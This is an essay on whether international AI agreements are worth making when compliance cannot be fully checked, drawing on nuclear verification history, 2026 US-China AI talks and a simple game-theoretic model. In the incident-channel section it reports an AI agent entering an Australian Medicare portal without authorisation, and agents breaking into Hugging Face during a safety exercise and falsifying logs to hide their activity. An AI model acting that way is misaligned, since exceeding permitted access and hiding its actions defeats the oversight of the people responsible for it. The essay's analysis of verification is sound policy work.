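# Are AI agreements worth having when compliance cannot be fully checked?

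## What verification means and what the dispute is about

Rival governments have agreed to restrictions on nuclear missiles and germ weapons, and they have begun to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose that two of them each promise not to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Training is the long computation that turns data into a working model, and it takes place in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. Neither government can see what the other's chips are doing, so one may keep its promise for years while the other trains a model that exceeds the limit. The dispute is about whether such a promise is still worth making.

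The answer depends in large part on verification. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) defines this, as United Nations bodies do, as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Computer scientists use the word differently, for testing whether a program behaves as expected. Monitoring is the part of verification that involves collecting the evidence. People often treat monitoring and verification as synonyms, and then forget that somebody still has to decide what the evidence shows.

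### From the promise to the response

Before anyone collects evidence of compliance, the parties have to settle what counts as a breach, preferably in terms that an outsider could observe. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators limited missile launchers rather than warheads. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, explains that they did so because satellites could in theory find launchers, whereas counting warheads required inspectors on Soviet soil, whom Moscow refused to admit. It would be hard to settle what breaches a promise not to build "dangerous" AI, because the parties could argue endlessly about what "dangerous" means. A limit on computing power would at least specify a quantity.

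Each party then makes a declaration, its own account of what it holds or does. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, the two governments exchanged detailed data on those missiles and notified each other before moving or destroying them. A false declaration can still be useful. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that a government that lies in its declaration has to keep any later false information consistent with the first lie and with whatever the other side observes. The other side can test that consistency through monitoring.

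Judging compliance is a separate, political step. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), analysts can sort and compare the evidence, but political leaders must decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters. They can disagree about the same country at the same time. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a newspaper report on the Senate hearings, describes Senator Jesse Helms citing military intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 it admitted to, while by his account the State Department and the CIA stood by the Soviet figure. There is also no agreed burden of proof. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), two researchers at Ohio State University argued that a government need not establish a breach beyond reasonable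 doubt. It can raise a suspicion and treat the other side's reply, whether forthcoming or evasive, as part of the evidence.

The last step is responding to a suspected breach. A government can ask for an explanation through diplomats, or through a joint commission if the treaty provides one. If the breach continues, the government can change its own forces to cancel the other side's gain, or leave the treaty. Good monitoring does not guarantee a response. The Congressional Research Service notes that during the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts expected Washington to do nothing about Soviet violations even if it detected them, because it would lack the military means or political will.

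### Satellites, inspectors and time

Most of the evidence in nuclear arms control has come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other intelligence tools that it uses without the other side's help. States would run these systems with or without a treaty, but a treaty can protect them. In the SALT agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or hide their forces from them, but did not define the term. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the usual American explanation was that the Soviet Union would not recognise US listening posts in third countries as legitimate, while the United States would not accept a definition that left them out. Leaving the term undefined also let both sides use new technology as it became available.

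An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where a breach could occur. The Office of Technology Assessment lists eight types. Inspectors may confirm declared figures, watch the destruction of a weapon, permanently monitor a factory's gates, or ask to see a suspect site that was not declared. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors under the INF Treaty monitored only a prescribed area for a specific period, while national technical means were used to monitor all aspects of the activity the treaty covered.

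Inspections and satellites work best together. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that inspections at known factories and bases make it risky to cheat there, so a cheater has to build a second, secret set, which satellites may then find. But foreign inspectors may also learn military or commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty, and the host must prepare its sites to prevent that. In 1990, the INF inspections cost the United States about $40 million a year in direct spending. The office estimated that preparing many hundreds of sites for possible visits under the next treaty could have cost tens of billions.

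Detection must also be timely, which means finding a breach while the other parties can still respond and before the cheater has gained what it wanted. The Mershon Center paper worked through the case of a new Soviet missile, which had to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment. It rated the American chance of noticing covert work as fair to excellent at every stage except research. On the pessimistic assumption that the chance was only one half at each of the other four stages, the probability that all four escaped notice would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent, in a programme that took at least ten years. This calculation treats the four chances as independent, so it probably understates the risk, because a government that is good at hiding a factory is probably good at hiding a test as well. AI leaves much less time for detection. A training run,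 the computation that produces a model from data, lasts weeks or months, and testing the model doesn't require anything like a long-range missile launch.

### Unverified, unverifiable and partly verifiable agreements

An unverified agreement has no procedure for checking compliance, whether or not checking would be possible. One example is the Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed long-range nuclear warheads at the end of 2012.

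An agreement is unverifiable if the parties could not reliably detect each other's breaches with any means they have or would accept. For example, a mutual promise that no military drone will choose its own targets is unverifiable as long as both governments refuse to let anyone examine the drones' hardware and software.

In a partly verifiable agreement, the parties can detect breaches of only some duties, or only large breaches. The SALT II treaty of 1979 is an example. The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite with high confidence. But the treaty also barred new missiles from exceeding the volume of existing ones by more than five percent, and *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* reports that the United States knew the existing volumes only to within about ten percent.

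Countries can choose to leave an agreement unverified. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed checks because neither side had an interest in evading reductions it had already announced. The United States and Russia kept inspecting each other's missiles under START, an older treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but the Congressional Research Service points out that these inspections did not let them verify the new limit. The two countries had never agreed which warheads counted, so each declared its own number.

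### How good is good enough

No government can be certain that a rival is complying. Specialists therefore avoided the word "verifiability", which suggests that certainty is possible, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service paper (1982). They spoke instead of the adequacy of verification and rated their confidence in it from very low to high. Politicians decided how much confidence to demand, and American administrations set two different standards.

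In the 1970s, verification was considered "adequate" if it would reveal any militarily significant breach in time to respond. President Jimmy Carter applied this standard to SALT II, saying in *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the American Newspaper Publishers Association* (Carter, 1979) that "any cheating which might affect our national security would be discovered in time". On this view, small breaches did not count against a treaty. Mershon Center researchers agreed, writing that the purpose of verification was to secure the treaty's benefits, not to win legal points. But they defined verification as adequate when the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. That test is easier to pass, because a government may be deterred by checks that would in fact have missed its cheating.

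Officials under President Ronald Reagan thought the standard too lax and replaced it in the 1980s with "effective" verification. They believed that the Soviet Union had shown it would break treaties even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would be harmed politically if it ignored such violations. American monitoring therefore had to detect lesser violations too. Dewey adds that the new standard emphasized on-site inspection, and that the administration judged that the provisions of SALT II, among others, did not meet it.

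The gap narrowed when the Reagan administration had its own treaty to defend. Its arms adviser Paul Nitze told senators in 1988 that no system of checks could rule out a few hidden INF missiles somewhere in the Soviet Union. But he said the treaty ensured that a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and would become less reliable because the Soviets could not test-fire it. Carter's officials could have made much the same argument. By 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment found broad agreement in both parties on the older minimum, detecting militarily significant violations in time for a correction, but much less agreement on which violations were significant. It concluded that there is no objective or quantifiable answer to how much verification is enough. According to SIPRI, it had also never been clear how far worries about verification expressed a wish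 for enforceable treaties, and how far they were a convenient way for governments to avoid treaties they did not want.

### Why AI is hard to check

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, observes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. A finished AI model is a computer file that anyone who holds it can copy. Inspectors who watch workers cut up a missile know that it is gone, but if they watch an engineer delete a model, they can't tell whether copies remain elsewhere. Mittelsteadt adds that AI programs run without any outward sign, that training produces software even its makers struggle to read, and that governments and companies guard this software closely because they are competing.

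The same computers can do both permitted and forbidden work. Chips that could train a banned model spend most of their time on lawful work, such as training smaller models or answering customers' questions, so a photograph of a data centre shows its capacity but not its use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count the difficulty of telling these uses apart among the core obstacles to verification, because a cheating state would disguise the work. They expect that outward measurements such as power consumption would probably not be enough to distinguish them. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites. Clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together complete a run that would otherwise need one very large and conspicuous data centre.

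AI capability can also rise without more hardware, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. A compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which an agreement forbids a training run or requires a declaration, therefore becomes less effective over time. A run below the threshold may produce a model that a few years earlier would have required a run above it. Both governments could comply fully and still end up with what they had meant to prevent. Baker suggests that the parties would have to keep revising the threshold.

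Most proposals for monitoring AI training begin with counting chips, because chips are physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers. Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them into the data centres, but that the great majority of other methods needed years of research first.

### The two positions

Critics of weakly checked agreements hold that they bind the honest party and let the other cheat. In an open country the press and the legislature will expose a breach, so the government keeps its word whatever its rival does. Dewey complained that Moscow could follow American compliance by reading the news. The cheater gains what the agreement forbids, while the honest party may relax its defences more than the facts justify, which critics call the lulling effect. Mistrust can also undermine an agreement when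 neither side set out to cheat. Baker argues that weak checks give a state less to fear from breaking the rules and more reason to break them first, and the Mershon Center authors expected almost any agreement without checks to collapse under mutual suspicion. Some critics doubt that even good detection would help. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* charged that the United States had failed since 1961 to react effectively to Soviet violations. Scher and Thiergart conclude that agreements on a technology with stakes as high as AI's must be backed by verification.

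Supporters compare an imperfect agreement with having no agreement. Carter told the publishers that the alternative to SALT II was no treaty, rather than a perfect one. A White House statement from the same debate, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, cited a Senate committee's finding that without the treaty the Soviets would be free to conceal more. Decades later, a speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing made a similar case for the INF Treaty, saying that violations are easier to expose and reverse inside a treaty than outside it. Mittelsteadt argues that checks that would miss some cheating can still discourage it, because the cheater cannot be sure which breach will be detected. On this view, even a promise without checks is useful because it sets a norm for judging later conduct, signals a government's intentions, and makes each side's expectations of the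 other more stable. It can also bring officials into regular contact. The Congressional Research Service reports that after fifteen years of START, many analysts cited this cooperation, more than the detection of cheating, as the main reason to continue the treaty's checks.

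## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have agreed on little about AI so far. Since 2024 their presidents have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to set up a dialogue and a channel for warnings about AI incidents, and to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these promises limits how powerful an AI system either country may build or includes a procedure for checking compliance.

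### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that this was not a formal agreement. The two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

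The clearest breach would be a system that could launch nuclear weapons without an order from any person. It is harder to judge a case in which a computer recommends a strike, using warning data that only it has processed, and an officer has five minutes to approve it. The officer makes the decision but may have little control over it, and the 2024 wording does not settle whether that is a breach.

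The statement has not been verified, and neither side could reliably detect a breach. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show whether launch orders pass through a person or a program. The United States could learn of Chinese cheating only from a spy, an intercepted message or the launch itself.

Still, an honest government would lose very little if the other cheated. A state might secretly automate its missile launches so that it could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders, but it would run a greater risk of launching by accident. That risk would also endanger the other state, which could not reduce the danger by automating its own launches. This probably explains why the two governments could make the promise without any checks. It also means that the promise required little of them, and according to The Standard's *China US should work together to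 promote AI development governance Beijing*, little further cooperation on AI followed before 2026.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials had already met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion moved on to politics and trade. They trace the revival of talks to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. President Donald Trump visited Beijing the next month, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation that he and Xi had agreed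 to intergovernmental talks. The first round took place in September, during trade consultations.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced the result on 25 and 26 September. The White House described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described a dialogue on artificial intelligence "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" and a communication channel for "AI-related incidents" (*Urgent*, 2026).

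The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua kept using "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the difference may do no harm for now. But elsewhere the term usually means a system far more capable than any human, and if a later official read the channel's name that way, hardly any incident would qualify for it.

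Both governments would notice if one of them stopped attending the dialogue. Breaches of the channel are harder to identify. A breach would presumably mean knowing about a serious incident that affects the other country and saying nothing, but Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Without clear rules on this, a government that stays silent can say the incident was too small to report.

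If only one side reports, it reveals its failures, and perhaps details of how its models behave, and learns nothing in return. It can limit that loss by reporting less or not at all. Relying on the channel would do more harm if officials took the other side's silence as a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and leader of the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Taiwanese news outlet UDN reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. It is unclear whether the round took place that day or produced anything. Three days before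 it was due, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### What the channel needs in order to work

A government can only pass on a warning it has received. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks later.

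Australia is not a party to the American-Chinese channel, but the case shows what could go wrong with it. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the White House could not have warned Beijing during those twelve weeks unless it knew about the intrusion. If Chinese technicians had found the agent first and traced it to an American company, they would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an American attack. When the warning came, Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected that Washington had known all along.

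Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that Washington and Beijing would each first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side alerts the other. They would probably also need technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

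The experts VOA interviewed would set different thresholds. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Medicare intrusion would meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. An agent that entered a portal and left it working would probably fall below that threshold. A low threshold would produce many alerts, each disclosing something about a company's systems, while a high one would leave out small intrusions in which officials might see a pattern before a large one happened.

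Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government that has ordered an attack is unlikely to announce it. A government could still use the channel to deny responsibility for an attack it did not order. Sisson adds that if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

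Even a strict reporting law would work only if companies knew what their systems had done. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company relying on those logs could have reported in good faith that nothing had happened.

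The channel would also have to stay open during a crisis. The American and Chinese militaries have had an agreement since 1998 on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. During a dispute over Taiwan, either side might mistake a runaway program for an attack. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful at such times, though he expects its durability to depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

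### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed. According to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and ruled out letting SI act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

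These sentences cover different decisions. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of a single target, whereas a rule about launching a major operation would let the drone make that choice once a general had ordered the operation. The Czech news site Centrum.cz raised the same problem in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, noting that the administration had not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

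VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The nearest Chinese wording is broader and doesn't mention weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". If a Chinese unit used a weapon that Bessent's version forbids, Beijing could say it had never accepted that version. By contrast, the 2015 pledge against commercial hacking had public wording that both the American and Chinese leaders endorsed.

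On the broad reading, breaches would be routine in a war between machines, and outsiders could rarely detect them, because footage of a drone strike does not show whether an operator approved it. On the narrow reading, a breach is hard to imagine, since governments do not usually let software start a major operation.

The two readings also differ in what an honest side would give up. A ship whose crew had to approve every shot at a swarm of incoming drones would respond more slowly than one that let its computer fire, and it could be lost. A government that only promised to have a person order major operations would give up almost nothing, because it would have done so anyway. The stricter the promise, the more an honest side would lose if the other side cheated, so a government that wanted the strict reading would have more need of checks. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed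 to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance.

The two militaries have a procedure for reviewing how they implement their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reported that their officers met in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting to go over the past year's implementation. These reviews cannot prove that every captain followed the rules, but they let each side raise particular incidents and ask for an explanation. Officers could do the same for AI only if they had written rules on its use to compare incidents with.

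### What both governments were doing meanwhile

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without buying the hardware. According to World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*, they also required licences for exports of advanced chips to countries including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The rules could hurt China, which had been on course to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

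China's Commerce Ministry said that the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders, meaning the truce in their trade war. It threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers need. The AI promises do not cover chips, so the chip rules do not breach them. But the quarrel suggests that in a dispute over the Shenzhen understanding, each government might cite a conversation that the other remembers differently.

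Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and the race for better AI. He told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. He said human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That is easier to believe on the narrow reading, because a promise that applied to individual strikes would restrict one of the main uses both militaries want for AI.

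Both countries are working towards faster and more autonomous forces. In *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, Frudd (2026) writes that on 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Neither effort breaks the understanding by itself, because officers could still approve what the machines do. But Liao worries that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendation. They would then be involved in every decision, but only to approve what the machine recommended.

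The United States could settle part of this through its own laws. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them. Such a law would let American courts and legislators check the US military's compliance, but it would not help anyone check China's. It would also revive the old complaint that an open country's promises are easier to police than a closed one's.

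### Talking and signing

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China*, which supports talks, voluntary norms and a crisis hotline but opposes formal limits. The paper warns that talks can drift into binding commitments that hold back the side that honours them, especially when officials want something to announce at a summit. Its examples are the naval treaty of 1922, which Japan left, and the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. It argues that AI would be worse because a research programme that complied with a treaty would look the same as one that did not, and because nobody can count a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in a way that tracks what the model can do. The point about parameters is sound, but most proposals would start by counting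 chips instead.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, defends the dialogue but thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two compare methods. MacCarthy and Schonander, who also defend the dialogue, say it should not aim even at shared norms.

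Such exchanges can be faked, since Chinese officials could say that they take a risk very seriously and do nothing about it. Sheehan agrees that Americans could not take their word for it. But he argues that over a series of meetings it often becomes obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards, which is useful evidence of what it might do. He also argues that without any information, leaders on both sides will assume that the other is racing ahead with no safeguards. His argument depends on who attends the meetings. R Street and Brookings both complain that Beijing sent too few technical people to the earlier talks, and R Street thinks that Washington repeated the mistake when it put the Treasury in charge.

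Another objection is that sharing testing methods can teach a rival how to build what the tests look for. Sheehan concedes that the line between testing and building can be fine, but he would share methods that improve safety much more than capability. He would probably share one that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. Those percentages are illustrative, and nobody can reliably measure either one, so in practice officials would rely on their technical experts' judgment.

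The sharper disagreement is with people who want the dialogue to produce limits. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has called for agreements that would somewhat constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities, while Triolo has suggested red lines in areas such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. McGuire expects little in the near term, however, and said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

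Shared definitions would help without setting such limits. If the two governments agreed that any agent's unauthorised entry into a government system must be reported within, say, 72 hours, no American company would have to build a weaker model. If China then did not report an intrusion that American technicians had traced, the United States would know that China had broken a specific promise. R Street could reasonably object that a reporting threshold may later become a threshold for prohibition. Staged plans for AI agreements are designed to move from weak commitments to stronger ones, and MacCarthy and Schonander themselves acknowledge that red lines might eventually be added to the agenda.

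In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on a limit first, by Bessent's account, and announced no definitions. R Street might not object, since it supports consensus about military AI as a goal, but neither it nor the defenders recommended starting with a rule whose terms nobody had defined. The two presidents are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida, where they could at least define a "major" military operation.

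## What an agreement can and cannot do when compliance is hard to check

A government considering breaking an agreement in secret weighs g, what it would gain if undetected, against c, what it would lose if caught. Let p be the probability that the other parties detect the breach in time to respond. If timely detection wipes out the gain, the average value of cheating is (1 − p) × g − p × c, compared with zero for keeping the agreement. Cheating is therefore worse than complying when p is greater than g/(g + c).

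### How good the checks must be

Suppose a government's gain from undetected cheating, g, is 10 and its loss if caught, c, is 30. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure a government's gains on such a scale. Then g/(g + c) is 10/40, so checks deter cheating if they have more than a 25 percent chance of catching it in time. Now suppose leaders think cheating could win them a decisive prize, such as an AI lead that no rival could ever close, and put g at 90. With the same loss if caught, the required probability rises to 90/120, or 75 percent. Checks with a 30 percent chance of catching cheating would be good enough in the first case but far too weak in the second.

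A government decides whether to cheat based on its own estimates of these quantities, so one that overestimates the prize or its own secrecy may cheat even though the checks are good. Late detection also does little to deter cheating. A cheater caught only after securing its gain of 90 loses 30 and is still 60 ahead.

The parties could instead raise the penalty for getting caught. With a prize of 90, a penalty of 270 would bring the required probability of detection back down to 25 percent. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) calculated how much punishment a treaty needs in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, using a model of two countries that would each set tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. As the tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of abandoning the treaty for two periods is enough to protect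 a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of abandoning it permanently cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The model assumes that the other country always notices a violation, so the limit would be lower still with unreliable monitoring.

Retaliation also hurts the government that carries it out, and a cheater's lost reputation doesn't compensate its victim, as Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law*. States may therefore prefer a weaker promise with smaller penalties, even if they expect more breaches. A government that knows its rival will hesitate to retaliate will expect to lose little by cheating.

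The condition leaves out the fear that the rival will cheat, because it values compliance at zero, which is right only if the rival complies too. In the earlier example, with a prize of 10 and a cost of 30, suppose the government expects to lose 20 by complying because its rival will probably pull ahead in secret. To deter cheating, the expected result of cheating must now be worse than a loss of 20, which requires a detection probability above 75 percent instead of 25. A government that doesn't want to win may therefore need as much deterring as one that sees a decisive prize, because it distrusts its rival.

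### What a signature reveals

How much a government fears its rival depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to cheat, and the rival's signature on an agreement is some evidence about that. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 50 of 100 possible rivals are honest and 50 would cheat. If 90 percent of the honest ones and 60 percent of the cheaters sign, 45 of the 75 signatories are honest. Seeing a rival sign should therefore raise the government's estimate of the chance that it is honest from 50 to 60 percent.

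If cheaters sign as often as honest states, the belief that a signer is honest stays at 50 percent. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because a dishonest sender loses nothing by sending it. A costly signal is one that a cheater would lose more by sending than an honest state would, so cheaters send it less often. Governments do sometimes sign treaties as cheap talk. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), some states joined human rights treaties to please an audience at home or abroad and never seriously intended to comply.

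Refusing to sign can reveal more about a state than signing does. In the example, 5 honest states and 20 cheaters refuse, so the estimated chance that a refusing state is honest falls to 20 percent. Cheaters sign partly to avoid this suspicion.

Suppose next that the agreement includes inspections that would catch 40 percent of cheaters and never accuse an honest state. Of the 30 dishonest signatories, inspectors would catch 12 and miss 18. If they find nothing when they inspect a rival, it is either one of the 45 honest signatories or one of the 18 missed cheaters, so the probability that it is honest rises to 45 out of 63, or 71 percent. A government can therefore learn something from inspections that find nothing, even if they would miss most cheaters.

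Agreeing to be inspected is also evidence that a state intends to comply. Guzman (2003) lists three ways states can make a commitment more credible: writing it as a formal treaty, accepting compulsory settlement of disputes, and setting up monitoring. Each makes a later violation more damaging to the state that commits it, so a state that intends to comply has less reason to object. But honest states also refuse inspections to protect unrelated secrets, so a refusal is weaker evidence of an intent to cheat than it seems.

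Whether 60 or 71 percent is enough depends on what the honest party stands to lose. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, it gains 20 if both sides comply and loses 30 if it complies while the rival cheats. It would then break even if it were 60 percent confident that the rival would comply. The signature alone therefore gives it no reason to join, but adding the weak inspections makes joining worthwhile. If the agreement also made it careless about its defences, it would lose more from cheating and would need better evidence before joining.

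### How an unchecked promise can still work

Some agreements need no checks because nobody wants to break them. In what game theorists call a coordination problem, each party mainly wants to do the same as the others, so they only have to agree on a rule. Guzman and Meyer argue that a non-binding text is enough here, because once everyone expects the same rule, following it is in each party's own interest. Cheating brings no gain, so the compliance condition holds even with almost no chance of detection. A shared scale for the severity of AI incidents would probably be such a rule, since neither the United States nor China gains anything by misreading the other's alerts. Honest reporting of incidents is not a coordination problem, because each government would rather hide its own failures.

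Shared definitions also help when the parties have reasons to cheat. Chayes and Chayes describe how, in the early years of the first SALT agreement, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while modifying them, although it had promised not to deliberately conceal its forces from Soviet satellites. SALT II banned shelters that interfered with satellite checks. A clearer rule makes it harder for a government to mistake a rival's corner-cutting for cheating, or to excuse its own cheating that way. But a long list of prohibitions can backfire, because governments may treat anything it omits as permitted.

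A government that breaks its word may also find it harder to make agreements later, but only if others learn of the breach. This loss of reputation is part of c in the compliance condition, and a government has little reason to worry about it if detection is unlikely.

A country's own officials and laws can help keep it in compliance even when no other country is watching. Chayes and Chayes argue that civil servants normally follow established rules, partly because reconsidering every decision takes time and effort, so an official who proposes openly violating a treaty has a lot of persuading to do. Their example is from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence. Congress insisted that its tests comply with the traditional reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences. The Defense Department created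 a legal unit to check every proposed test against detailed rules, and Chayes and Chayes say the unit applied them conscientiously.

But the rules were classified, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. The unit usually approved tests because of design limits that the testers knew about but outsiders might not be able to observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. So the promise restrained the United States, but Moscow had little reason to believe that it did.

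An agreement also gives other countries a standard by which to condemn a breach. Without the ABM Treaty, Chayes and Chayes write, a Soviet missile defence would have been lawful, and the United States would have responded with a limited military or political move. Building the same system in violation of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship. They also think a government comes under pressure when it has to explain suspicious conduct repeatedly, because its excuses run out. For AI, this pressure would work only once somebody had evidence to ask about, perhaps from a defector or a leaked document.

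### How it can do harm

If governments keep unchecked promises mostly because of pressure from their own officials and courts, such promises bind an open country more than a closed one, as critics of weakly checked agreements complain. Verification reduces this difference because foreign inspections and satellite monitoring put similar pressure on both.

Democracies are not always more faithful to their treaties, though. Chayes and Chayes say it is unclear whether they are, and cite an American court decision that Congress may override a treaty if it sees fit. The United States also tested the limits of its own promises with the silo shelters. The critics' complaint is more convincing about secret breaches, such as secretly training an AI model, than about open ones.

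A weak agreement can also take the place of a better one. Governments that have signed something can tell the public that they have dealt with the problem, and the officials who might have negotiated ways to check compliance move on to other work. This is hard to show in any particular case, because nobody knows what the governments would otherwise have agreed to. But the possibility matters to the debate over why states usually keep their treaties.

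### Why states mostly comply

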